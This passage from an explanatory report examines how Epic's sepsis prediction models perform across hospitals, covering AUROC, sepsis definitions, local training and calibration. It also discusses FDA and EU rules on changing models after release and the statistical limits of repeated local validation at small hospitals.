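A higher cut-off would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have caught fewer cases than the 33% caught at the low cut-off. The choice of cut-off also cannot explain the AUROC, which covers all cut-offs. The argument about local tuning is stronger, because the test did not measure how well a locally tuned version would have done.

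Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The researchers had written that the model caught sepsis a clinician had missed in only 7% of patients with sepsis. Since 183 is 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, both figures probably refer to the same patients. Whether that is a good result depends on the burden of the other alarms, about 37 for each of these patients.

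Part of the dispute came from how sepsis was labeled. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital that compares its own test results with a vendor's should first check that both used the same definition of the condition.

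Test results also depend on when the predictions are made. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the model could not tell high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment. The first version used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A test that includes predictions made after a doctor suspects sepsis partly measures the doctor's judgement.

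Other hospitals got different results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the first version of Epic's sepsis model and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In one of the studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals and was lowest at the two with the most sepsis (12% of patients). The model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

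Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which uses boosted trees and lets each hospital train it on local records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, all of which had trained it locally. To make the sites comparable, they used the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

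| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients flagged who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version did better at every site than the first, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Even after local training, the cut-offs differed widely between sites and did not simply follow the local sepsis rate. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, probably far fewer.

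The last row matters because the model's scores in the first hour are unreliable without a blood count. Following Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. Including them as missed cases lowers the sensitivity from 60% to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some of these patients may have been obviously ill on arrival, so missing them would matter less.

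The share of correct alarms also depends on whether patients or predictions are counted. The table counts each patient once. The model makes a new prediction every 15 minutes, and if each prediction counts separately and must be followed by sepsis within four hours, only 2 to 4% of alarms are correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that most studies of such models do not validate them comprehensively. Nurses experience something closer to the 2 to 4% figure unless the software silences repeat alarms.

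All four health systems in the study had trained the model locally, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from local data and how much from the new design. The model was also raising alarms during the test, which could have made its scores too high. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in the sepsis rate after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

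Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model silently, so clinicians never saw its scores. Before that, they had trained it on about 250,000 local encounters, which shows that "local training" in a commercial product can mean something very different from adaptation with a few labels. The test then covered three definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC |
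|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1, for reporting hospital quality | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, for public-health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The predictions were the same for every definition of sepsis, so a hospital could report an AUROC of 0.85 or 0.94 for one model depending on the definition it chose. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75.

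Calibration was poor under every definition of sepsis. For Sepsis-3, the expected calibration error was 0.05, worse than the 0.029 that a model giving every patient a risk of zero would have scored. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Doctors can use such a score to decide whom to check first, but not to tell a patient how likely sepsis is.

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic responded to the meta-analysis by saying that most of the pooled studies tested its first-generation models and that it advises customers to validate and customise models locally. In August 2025, however, Epic reported that more than 100 health-care organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second.

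None of these studies shows whether the model improved patients' outcomes. Such evidence is scarce for other kinds of data too. In their review of AI-read ECGs, Chen and colleagues judge triage of a severe type of heart attack and screening for weak heart pumping to be the most advanced uses. Prospective or randomised studies of these two uses have shown faster care or more diagnoses. Chen and colleagues consider most other uses to be still at the validation stage.

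### What regulators and hospitals do

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical AI products before sale. If a manufacturer later retrains a product, it may need a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes, which the FDA reviews together with the product. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

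A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, the manufacturer's methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA wants each change to be specific enough to test. The plan should specify whether updates are automatic or manual, and whether they are the same for every customer or differ by clinical site or patient. The manufacturer must tell users on the label that the product contains machine learning and has such a plan.

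Local adaptation can therefore be part of an authorised product if the manufacturer planned for it. For example, a plan might let the manufacturer recalibrate a model at each hospital and require a minimum score on local test patients before the new version goes live. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the guidance also explains which changes still need a new submission. Its recommendations are not legally binding.

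Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act similarly allows a high-risk system to continue learning after release without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance and documented them for the original assessment. Under Article 25, anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. This could apply to a hospital that retrains a purchased model in a way the manufacturer had not planned for. As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices.

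Neither set of rules ensures that a hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it. Wong and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey of American hospitals, write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without this testing. Even the four health systems in their study could not compare the old and new models side by side with the alarms hidden, because clinicians depended on the alarms.

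### Testing once or repeatedly

Traditional external validation tests a model once, at one or more hospitals that did not help develop it. Supporters of repeated local validation argue that the result does not carry over well to other hospitals or later years. The first Epic model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 within a single study, so its average of 0.65 was a poor guide to performance at any one hospital. Local adaptation makes a single validation even less useful, because each adapted copy is a new model that no outside study has tested.

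A model's accuracy also changes over time, because hospitals buy new laboratory equipment, admit different patients and revise their treatment rules, and doctors may respond to the model's alarms. A single test cannot detect these changes in accuracy. With repeated validation, a hospital would silently test each new version on recent local patients before use, then repeat the test at fixed intervals and after any major change in care or equipment.

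A large hospital system can do this. Mass General Brigham had about 240 sepsis cases a week during its test period, so Dutta and colleagues could compute a score for every week, and they found no decline. The label came from records that the hospitals already kept, so repeating the test took little work.

Small hospitals have far fewer events. The two smallest hospitals in the same study together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, so each would need about two years to see as many cases as the whole system saw in a week. Rarer events take even longer to collect. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year and a 2% event rate has 40 events a year, which gives a margin of error of 12 percentage points on a sensitivity of 80%. It would take two and a half years to collect 100 events and nearly ten to collect 385.

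Annual tests would often be misleading at a hospital with 40 events a year. If the model's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the hospital should expect it to catch 28 events instead of 32. But a model that still has a sensitivity of 80% will catch 28 or fewer in about one year in eleven by chance. A hospital that acted on every such result would sometimes retrain a working model with too few labels to do so safely.

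A second obstacle is staffing. An editorial published with the Michigan study, which Fierce Healthcare quotes, argued that health systems must employ data scientists to evaluate such models, just as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients. It also warned that complex models may present "insurmountable barriers" to local testing, in which case developers would have to publish more about how and where their models worked, or share code and data so that others could check. Testing is harder still when an expert has to label the test cases, as with seizures.

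These objections justify keeping external validation, which can supply far more events than a small hospital will ever have. But they are a weaker reason to skip local testing, because some serious failures show up with few labels or none. A hospital can count how many patients get no score, how many set off an alarm and how many inputs are missing. It can also compare the average predicted risk with the local event rate. With 2,000 patients and 40 events, it would easily notice an average predicted risk of 31% against a true rate of 2%, a gap that occurred with one of the language models for health records.

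Checking the labels takes some manual work. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen patient records to confirm that their database queries and sepsis definitions were accurate. This check is sensible, but it can only rule out common errors. Even if all 35 records are correct, the true error rate could be as high as about 8%.

Hospitals can also share the work. Riley and colleagues suggest combining records from several hospitals to reach the required number of patients. In Wong and colleagues' study, four systems each ran the same analysis on their own records and shared only the results, so they did not have to exchange patient data. A group of small hospitals could do the same with one set of definitions and one data scientist. They should still compare their results before pooling them, because a pooled score could look acceptable even if the model failed at one hospital.
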